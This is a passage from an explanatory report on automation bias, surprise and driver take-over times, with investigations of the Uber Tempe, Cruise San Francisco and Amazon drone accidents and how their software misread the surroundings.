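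People may learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from being warned about them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to an aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked more of the relevant readings, though still not all. These findings support the Defense Science Board's recommendation, quoted by Hawley and colleagues, that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

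Another option is to take away the automatic mode. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now requires Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, while crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This rule would not by itself have protected either of the jets shot down in 2003, because it relies on the software to classify the target correctly, and in each case the software had mistaken the jet for a type of missile that the rule exempts.

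### Confidence, grades and explanations

An operator who knows only an aid's average reliability cannot tell which pieces of advice to doubt. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions using a decision aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence as conditions changed. The second group had fewer stalls and abandoned ineffective responses sooner.

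The benefit depends on the displayed confidence being informative. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The matched public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and in service it might be. In the experiment, though, the cadets were responding to a label that gave no information about whether the advice was right.

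Graded alarms, which the NTSB has proposed for control towers, apply the same idea to warnings. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found no benefit from adding a third level to a two-level traffic alert, which is a reason to test the proposal before relying on it.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of an AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. People working with the AI did no better with explanations than without them. The participants were judging text, so the findings may not apply directly to radar screens. But an explanation based on a faulty radar track would have the same fault and could make a wrong identification more persuasive.

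### Recording a human judgement first

A system can also withhold its label until the operator has recorded a judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's task, everyone answered before seeing the advice. The matched public sample followed wrong AI advice in about 18% of the rounds where it occurred, far less often than Skitka's students did. This doesn't show that answering first caused the lower rate, because the two tasks were too different and Horowitz and Kahn had no group that saw the advice from the start.

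In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared explanations of AI advice with designs that made people think before accepting it, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. People who generally enjoy thinking hard about problems benefited most.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they had raised their threshold for accepting advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Recording a judgment first would still help where the machine's mistakes do more harm than the human's, as with a system that too readily labels aircraft hostile, but it would be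 harmful where the machine is usually right about something that people overlook.

Making a first judgement before seeing the machine's label also takes time. Horowitz and Kahn allowed up to 10 seconds for this judgement, which is a quarter of the time left if a contact is 40 seconds away.

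## Experiments on surprise and taking over control

The people who identified aircraft in 10 seconds knew that a question was coming, but supervisors seldom get that warning. After half an hour of watching a machine work properly, they have to notice that something is wrong and understand it before they can act. Most experiments on this problem have used airline pilots or the drivers of partly automated cars.

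### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what people perceive and what they expected, and it often takes longer to resolve. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that either can occur alone. A bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, and a slow, silent loss of airspeed can surprise a pilot without startling them.

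Startle causes acute stress, which can disrupt thinking and control of movement. People interpret new information within a "frame", their current understanding of the situation, and this frame also affects which procedures come to mind. Surprise causes trouble because people have to find a new frame when the facts stop fitting the old one, and stress can make that harder. A pilot may therefore know a procedure well and still not think of it, which could explain why neither copilot on Air France 447 called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

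### Pilots and the unexpected stall

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but they usually know which one is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment that Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams reported in 2013. They gave 18 pilots familiar emergencies, such as a stall, both as training presents them and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded well and consistently to the training versions. Their responses to the less predictable versions were slower and less appropriate, and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

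In an experiment with 20 airline pilots, Landman and colleagues checked how surprised the pilots were, which Casner's team did not report doing. After practising stall recovery in a moving simulator, each pilot encountered the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half of them met the unexpected stall first. The experimenters told pilots that the expected stall would begin at a landmark. For the unexpected one, they misled pilots into thinking that a new test about illusions of motion had begun, and just as the stall started, they asked for a rating of motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

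| Recovery step | Pilots who met the criterion, stall expected | Pilots who met the criterion, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down enough to end the stall and avoid another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, the pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot met more criteria in the unexpected stall than in the expected one. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but some of that increase came from the pilots looking away at the sickness scale.

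Looking away may also have affected the recovery steps. The simulated aircraft dropped a wing if the pilot did not stop the stall, so a pilot who responded late had more reason to level the wings before lowering the nose. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of surprise and distraction, which often occur together in a real cockpit.

Fear probably contributed little, because the pilots' anxiety did not differ significantly, while their average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10. All of them recovered, and on average they lost only about 190 feet more height in the unexpected stall. Many missed steps even when they expected the stall, so better-trained pilots might cope better with surprise. The experiment supports making simulator training less predictable, and pilots who trained on varied, unpredictable scenarios have since handled an unexpected event better.

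### How long drivers take to resume control

Experiments on automated cars usually measure take-over time, which runs from a request or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of conditions. The averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

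The next table shows how much various conditions changed the average within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available, instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no other task | +0.29 s |
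| A take-over request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, instead of by a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The effect of available time is better supported, and it makes long take-over times harder to interpret. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. Drivers in an emergency may respond quickly but brake or swerve dangerously, so a short average take-over time is a poor design target by itself.

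*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied take-overs with no emergency. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people in a simulator travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers with another task were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton objected to designing systems around the average or median driver, because many people take longer.

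### Why the slowest drivers matter most

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres per second. If it keeps its speed during the take-over, the distances are:

| Driver | Take-over time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 1.9 s | 59 m |
| Average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.7 s | 85 m |
| Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 s | 804 m |

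Suppose the car prompts the driver to take over when a stopped lorry is 219 m ahead, 7 seconds before the car would reach it. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 70 m, so the driver has to start braking within about 4.8 seconds. A driver with the average take-over time would manage this easily. The slowest driver would respond almost 19 seconds after hitting the lorry, although that person had no lorry ahead in the experiment and would probably have hurried with one there.

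The average time is a poor guide to how many drivers would miss the deadline. Two groups of drivers could both average 3 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.5 seconds in one and 2 seconds in the other. If their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 0.2% of the first group and 14% of the second would take longer than 4.8 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that average response times and their standard deviations tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a long average suggests a wide spread. But the averages omit drivers who never responded, and an experiment with a few dozen people is unlikely to include the one driver in many thousands who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show how much time is safe.

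A more urgent alarm may shorten some of the slow responses, and the car can also slow down while it waits for the driver. If it braked gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it would stop after 245 m and about 16 seconds, before the slowest driver had responded. To stop short of a lorry 219 m away, it would have to brake slightly harder. Stopping in a motorway lane also creates a risk of being hit from behind, and the car can only start braking in this way if it detects that the driver needs to take over.

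### Drivers who watch and do not brake

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested what happens when the car gives no warning. They recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. On a test track, each sat in a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved around either an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish, leaving about 3 seconds before the participant's car would reach the object.

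In the first of the three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself. Only one driver steered before the car braked. One was asleep, and 11 had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at some point during the drive.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake, but it reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. They also received clearer instructions, and 60 of them were taught about a week beforehand which hazards the car might not handle. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. In the second experiment, 5 of the 16 drivers crashed without the extra training, compared with 16 of the 60 who had it in the third. The training made little apparent difference, though the groups were small and some drivers faced a different object.

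The reminders did get drivers to watch the road more. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds, and all five drivers who crashed watched the road throughout the last 5 seconds. An eye-monitoring camera would have rated them attentive. They failed differently from the Tempe operator, who was looking away.

Hands on the wheel can be just as misleading. None of those five had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, while all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of it in the last 5 seconds. The 11 may have grabbed the wheel because they had understood that they needed to act, so this difference does not show that holding it prevented a crash. In the third experiment, the system reminded half of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not eliminate the crashes either. A sensor in the wheel can detect contact or force but not whether the driver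 expects the car to brake.

The five drivers most often explained that they had trusted the car, had realised too late that they had to act, or were unsure what their role required. One had been about to steer, but said, "I did not because I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Two said they had chosen not to intervene. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those who avoided a crash. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have overstated their trust to explain what they had done.

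*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator experiment with a similar result. Level 2 systems steer and control speed but need constant supervision. People supervising such a system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. The evidence that they also looked at the hazards later was much weaker.

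### When the clock should start

A reaction time has to be measured from some starting point, and many conflicts on the road have no obvious one. Suppose a car on a side road is approaching a junction where it should give way. A driver on the main road may see it long before there is any danger. If the reaction time is measured from that first sight, even a driver who responds promptly to the danger will appear to have taken many seconds to react.

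Johan Engström and colleagues proposed a solution in 2022, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises. They start timing the driver's response when the evidence first contradicts the driver's expectation. In this example, that could be when the other car can no longer stop comfortably before the junction. Evidence then accumulates until the driver stops believing that the car will give way, and brakes or swerves. Brake lights ahead at a red traffic light would not start the timing, because the driver expected them.

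Surprise can be expressed as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the driver had given to what happened. An event with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits. A computer can estimate these probabilities from recorded traffic. In a simpler version, human analysts mark when the surprising evidence began and when the conflict had become clear. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts:

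response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The researchers estimate a and b from drivers who had their eyes on the road. For illustration, if a were 0.5 seconds and b were 0.5, drivers would respond after 1 second to a conflict that became clear in 1 second, and after 2.5 seconds to one that took 4 seconds to become clear. This example shows why attentive drivers respond sooner when a conflict develops quickly.

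Several findings support making response time depend on the situation. Engström earlier compared experiments on drivers behind a braking vehicle, where average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the vehicles when the braking began explained 88% of the variation. Bontje and colleagues cite a comparison with real near misses in which a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than the human drivers. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a driver model responded much faster than people when it no longer had to accumulate evidence. The altered model also failed to avoid most collisions when an oncoming vehicle strayed slightly into its lane, because it chose the wrong manoeuvre.

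Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses the surprise-based model as a benchmark for its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company compares the software with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. The value of *a* is larger for conflicts with other vehicles than for those with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, so the simulated driver responds later to vehicles. This makes that part of the test easier to pass. The benchmark is more realistic than a fixed reaction time, but Waymo chooses how strict it is.

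*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* focuses on surprise about other road users. Extending the idea to surprise about one's own car could explain the test-track crashes. A driver who trusts the automation expects occasional obstacles and expects the car to handle them. An obstacle alone is therefore not surprising, and the surprise begins only when the car fails to react.

For example, suppose that each half second without braking is three times as likely if the car has failed to detect the obstacle as if it has detected it, and that the driver brakes once they think the car has probably failed. A driver who was 80% sure that the car would respond brakes after 1 second, while one who was 99% sure brakes after 2.5 seconds. At 70 km/h, with the obstacle 3 seconds away and hard braking at 7 m/s², the driver must start braking within about 1.6 seconds to stop in time, so the more confident driver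 would be too late despite seeing the same thing.

The calculation may overestimate the time drivers have, because a confident driver has no reason to worry until the car would normally have braked. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, that point came 2 seconds before the collision. A driver who waited until then would have had about 0.6 seconds left to start braking, though steering around the object might still have worked.

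In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found evidence that expectations matter in manual driving too. People in their virtual driving task braked more slowly but kept to their lane more precisely when distractors did not match their expectations. Steady steering is therefore weak evidence that a driver is ready to brake.

### From the simulator to the road

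Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. People in a simulator face no real danger, so they may respond less urgently, but they also know they are being studied, so they may be more alert than on a familiar journey. In 92 of the experiments, the same people took part under more than one condition. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time, so averages that include repeated trials probably underestimate how long a first, unexpected take-over would take.

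The test track was more realistic, but a backup safety driver rode in the car and some participants said that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% may therefore overstate how many drivers would hit a real obstacle. It could also understate the problem, since people who have used a system for months without trouble may trust it more than people who have used it for 30 minutes, though they may instead have learned its weaknesses.

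Like the vigilance experiments, these results are better evidence that an effect exists than of how often it occurs on real roads. How often it occurs depends on how frequently the automation fails and whether drivers have seen it fail before.

Driver-monitoring cameras can detect closed eyes and long glances away, which are worth preventing, but gaze alone cannot confirm that the driver has understood the scene. Alternatively, the person can drive and the automation can step in when a camera detects distraction. This keeps the driver involved while the computer waits to intervene, though the computer must still recognise the hazard.

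### Operators at a distance

Some automated vehicles have a supervisor in a control room instead of the driver's seat. In remote driving, the supervisor steers and brakes over a data link. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control and the supervisor answers questions, such as whether it may pass a parked lorry. A delay on the link matters much more in remote driving, because every correction has to travel over the link.

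The distance a vehicle covers before it obeys a remote driver is

distance = speed × (video delay + operator's response time + command delay)

Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, and the operator responds in 2.7 seconds, the average for drivers inside a car. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 42 m before it starts to brake. The video and command delays account for only 4 m of that. If the operator has been watching another vehicle and needs 10 seconds to understand the new scene and respond, the total rises to 143 m, and a faster connection could reduce it by at most 4 m.

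Steering is more sensitive to the link's delay. The operator in this example always sees the vehicle almost 3 m behind its true position, and may keep correcting an error that the last command has already fixed. People can partly adapt to a constant delay, but a varying delay is harder to allow for. At 10 km/h the vehicle travels less than a metre during the link's total delay, which makes remote driving much more manageable.

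No remote operator with these delays could stop the vehicle for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, because at 50 km/h the vehicle would reach them in 1.4 seconds. The vehicle has to handle such emergencies itself, and it should be able to stop safely if the link fails. An operator who can see the camera images as well as the software's labels can be more useful once the vehicle has stopped and is waiting for advice.

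## Investigations of automated vehicles and drones that misread their surroundings

In the driving experiments, researchers chose which hazard the car would fail to handle. After a real crash, investigators have to work out what failed, but an automated vehicle's logs give them details that no ship's officer or pilot could supply from memory. The logs can show when a sensor first detected an object, how the software classified it, where the software predicted it would go and what the vehicle planned to do. Investigators can therefore often tell whether detection, classification, prediction or action failed.

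### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV was driving itself along a dry, lit street in Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) that used lidar, radar and cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

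The next table follows the log in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her, with no motion history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | New label, no motion history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV | |
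| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Motion history lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | New label, no motion history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; braking is suppressed for one second |
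| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The radar detected the woman when the SUV was still about 110 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's design made no allowance for people who do that.

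Mislabeling the object did not have to lead to a collision, because a driver who can't tell whether a dark shape is a bicycle or a shopping trolley can still see that it is moving into the road.

### How one design choice led to the next error

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the SUV's path.

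Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no velocity, so after each change the software treated the moving woman as stationary. If the label then held for a fraction of a second, the software had a short position history again, but it also applied the goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction had her crossing the road. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 1.5 m sideways during the 1.1 seconds while the label kept switching, and the discarded positions would have shown that movement.

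By the time the software placed her in the SUV's path, it could no longer stop the vehicle in time within its braking limits. Under normal operation, it could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop under those limits, so the software would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment, it was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

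Uber's designers classed any collision that the SUV could not prevent within those limits as an emergency. When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", withholding planned braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. Uber had added this pause because the experimental software raised false alarms, and responding to them would have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

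That was a reasonable worry, since Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB's summary does not show whether needless braking caused any of these.

After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the SUV gently. A collision that can't be avoided within the limits is normally even harder to avoid a second later, so the SUV would brake hard only if the danger had eased during the pause. The design left the operator to handle the worst emergencies, but the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

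Removing the pause alone would not have been enough. On a rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact under the original limits would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If the braking had built up as quickly as Uber later allowed, the collision speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Switching off the Volvo system avoided these problems but also removed a check that used separate sensors and software.

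After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object kept its motion history when its label changed. It also removed action suppression and kept the Volvo braking system active. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software and reported that this version classified the woman correctly at 88 m and would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. This was the company's own simulation of one crash that its engineers had already studied, so it does not show how the software would have handled a different pedestrian. It also does not show which changes mattered, because it tested many at once.

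Uber also told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. But it had tested the change only at speeds up to 25 mph, from which a car can stop in about 9 m. The tests provide little evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, where unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous.

### The operator and the company

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Video from inside the SUV showed that she spent an extended period looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

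About 19 minutes earlier, the ADS had disengaged with an audible alert, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert. In the crash, the system gave her no usable alert, so she would have had to notice the problem herself.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator needed to start braking hard about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Zhang and colleagues found an average take-over time of 2.7 seconds, so she would have had to recognise the danger about 4.1 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was still in the lanes to the left. That seems feasible on a lit street, but even with her eyes on the road, she might have waited too long for the SUV to act. More than a quarter of the Volvo employees whose test car failed to brake watched the obstacle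 and still hit it.

The NTSB also held Uber partly responsible. It found that the company had not assessed risks properly, had supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way of dealing with their complacency, and it attributed these failures to a poor safety culture. Uber had relied mainly on the operator in an emergency without doing enough to ensure that she was watching the road. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

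### A pedestrian in the wrong place on the map

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco misjudged where a person was. The car, owned by General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, was crossing an intersection next to a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

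Cruise (2024) published a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the woman and the software correctly classifies her |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; last chance to avoid her by braking |
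| −0.3 | Last correct classification |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| +3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

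The Cruise car's detection and classification were correct until the Nissan struck the woman. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan indicated that they might collide. However, the software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's own path. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might knock her into the Cruise car's lane.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan struck her.

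Exponent also suggested that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid the woman even if its software had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, since software that reacted to the first collision would have had about two seconds to issue that command. A human driver is a lenient standard for the car, which had already detected both the woman and the Nissan and did not need a person's reaction time.

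The more serious error came after the impact, when the collision-detection software registered that the car had hit something but classed the event as a side impact. The software used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the car had been struck. The lidars could detect little of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

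The software wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. The software therefore did not recognize the position as a suitable place to stop, and the car moved forward again.

According to Exponent, failing to recognise the woman as a person made no difference at this stage, because the software responded the same way to a collision with any object other than a vehicle. Better classification might have prevented the Tempe crash, but to stay still this car needed an accurate position, or a rule against moving while something might be underneath it.

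One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time the car was dragging her. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered a fault mode. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

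Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the same situation.

The public evidence on this crash depends heavily on Cruise. Exponent worked from the company's data, could not guarantee that the data were complete, and did not review Cruise's safety culture or its technology as a whole. Many technical passages were removed from the published version of Exponent's report. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the outside investigators were not tasked with making safety-engineering recommendations.

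A law firm hired by Cruise examined what the company had told regulators. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the main meetings with officials the next day. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly.

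### Drones that shut down in the air

Two Amazon delivery drones misread their own height in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024, whereas the Uber and Cruise vehicles misread other people's positions or movements. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to register that the drones had landed. The software cut power to the first drone's six propellers 217 feet (66 m) above the ground, and the second drone shut down four minutes later at 183 feet.

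An object dropped from 66 m hits the ground in less than four seconds, so a supervisor would have had almost no chance to restart the propellers. Cutting the power is safe only on the ground, so the software needed very strong evidence of a landing before doing it.

The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was a wrong altitude indication caused by a recent software update. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain. The trigger for the false readings that day is less certain, because the copied record lists visual flying conditions and does not mention rain. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, Amazon said it later paused flights because dust was interfering with the altitude sensors.

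Amazon's previous model had backup landing sensors, which the company removed from this one. Bloomberg's sources thought these sensors would probably have prevented the crashes. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that Amazon called that reporting "misleading" and objected to the assumption that a different system would have prevented a past accident. A sensor that detects contact with the ground would at least not be vulnerable to the same optical interference as a lidar. The software could also compare each height reading with the one before, since a drone cannot descend 66 m in an instant. DroneXL (2025) reports that the FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing in March 2025, but Amazon did not explain in detail how it had fixed the lidar problem.

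In another accident at Pendleton, a correct detection led to a collision. On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing how the same model would respond to an aircraft overhead. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the test drone. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the test drone detected the other aircraft, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then unexpectedly took off again, began to oscillate and crashed.

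The NTSB blamed the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. The report does not establish whether the drone failed to detect the cart or detected it but prioritized avoiding the other aircraft, and those faults would need different repairs. The report also lists the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings, although it describes the descent as the drone's own response.

### A crane that went up after the survey

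On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona, in clear, calm weather. NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes accident records, has the investigators' account of the first collision in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops each morning and again around midday. That morning they scanned at about 06:58 and found no obstructions.

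The mobile crane had arrived at 05:30, but its operator did not raise the boom until between 07:30 and 08:00. The scan was therefore probably accurate when the crew made it but out of date an hour later. At 09:49 the first drone, flying at about 200 feet, struck the boom about 1.25 miles from the drone's base.

The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first collision. Flight data in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) show it flying north and then turning east at almost the same height before it hit the crane at 09:58. The records do not explain why the second flight went ahead after the first drone was lost. This may be the most important question about the accident, because the loss was new evidence that something was wrong on that route.

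The records are factual, give no probable cause, and do not establish whether either drone's sensors detected the crane. DroneDJ reports that an Amazon spokesperson said an internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, though Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. More inspections would shorten how long a survey can be out of date, but a crane takes half an hour to raise, so a drone that flies between inspections still needs to detect it.

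### How far these errors resemble human ones

Like the fixed belief of the officer on the Helge Ingstad, the Cruise car's side-impact classification determined what happened next and persisted despite later evidence. But the officer considered new evidence and misinterpreted it, while the Cruise software apparently had no way to use the resistance at the car's wheels or the legs in the camera image as evidence that a person was underneath. A rested or less hurried officer might have reconsidered, but the car needed different software to do so.

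The changing labels in Tempe are harder to match with a human error. People more often keep a wrong label for too long, as the Vincennes crew did with "F-14". Uber's software changed its label readily, but each change erased the record of how the object had been moving, which a person who changed their mind about the object would not normally forget. The closest human parallel is a handover in which information gets lost, as the tanker's name was on the Helge Ingstad.

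Uber's action suppression, which paused the system for one second whatever the hazard, resembles the design of other automated systems more than it resembles human perception. The rules that limited false alarms from the frigate's navigation system and Flight 447's stall warning also suppressed real alarms. People raise their thresholds too, but they can lower them again when they see a child's face or hear a shout.

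Errors also vary more between people than between copies of the same software. The crews of the Sides and the Vincennes reached opposite judgements about the same airliner. Two Amazon drones running the same software shut down four minutes apart. A second copy of a system is therefore a poor check on the first. Shared software is easier to correct, however, because one update can reach every copy. Cruise could update 950 cars at once, while a navy cannot correct all its watch officers that way. An update only helps if engineers know what to change. For the drones that hit the crane, the published records do not yet show whether the fault lay in the sensors, the software or the decision to launch the second flight.

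## Crash reports, recalls and fleet data

Investigators of the Tempe and Cruise crashes had detailed logs of each crash. A regulator watching thousands of vehicles usually has much less detail about each incident, often a short form from the company or a bystander's video. But fleet records also cover mistakes that hurt nobody, and they can show whether a mistake recurs after a repair.

### What companies have to report

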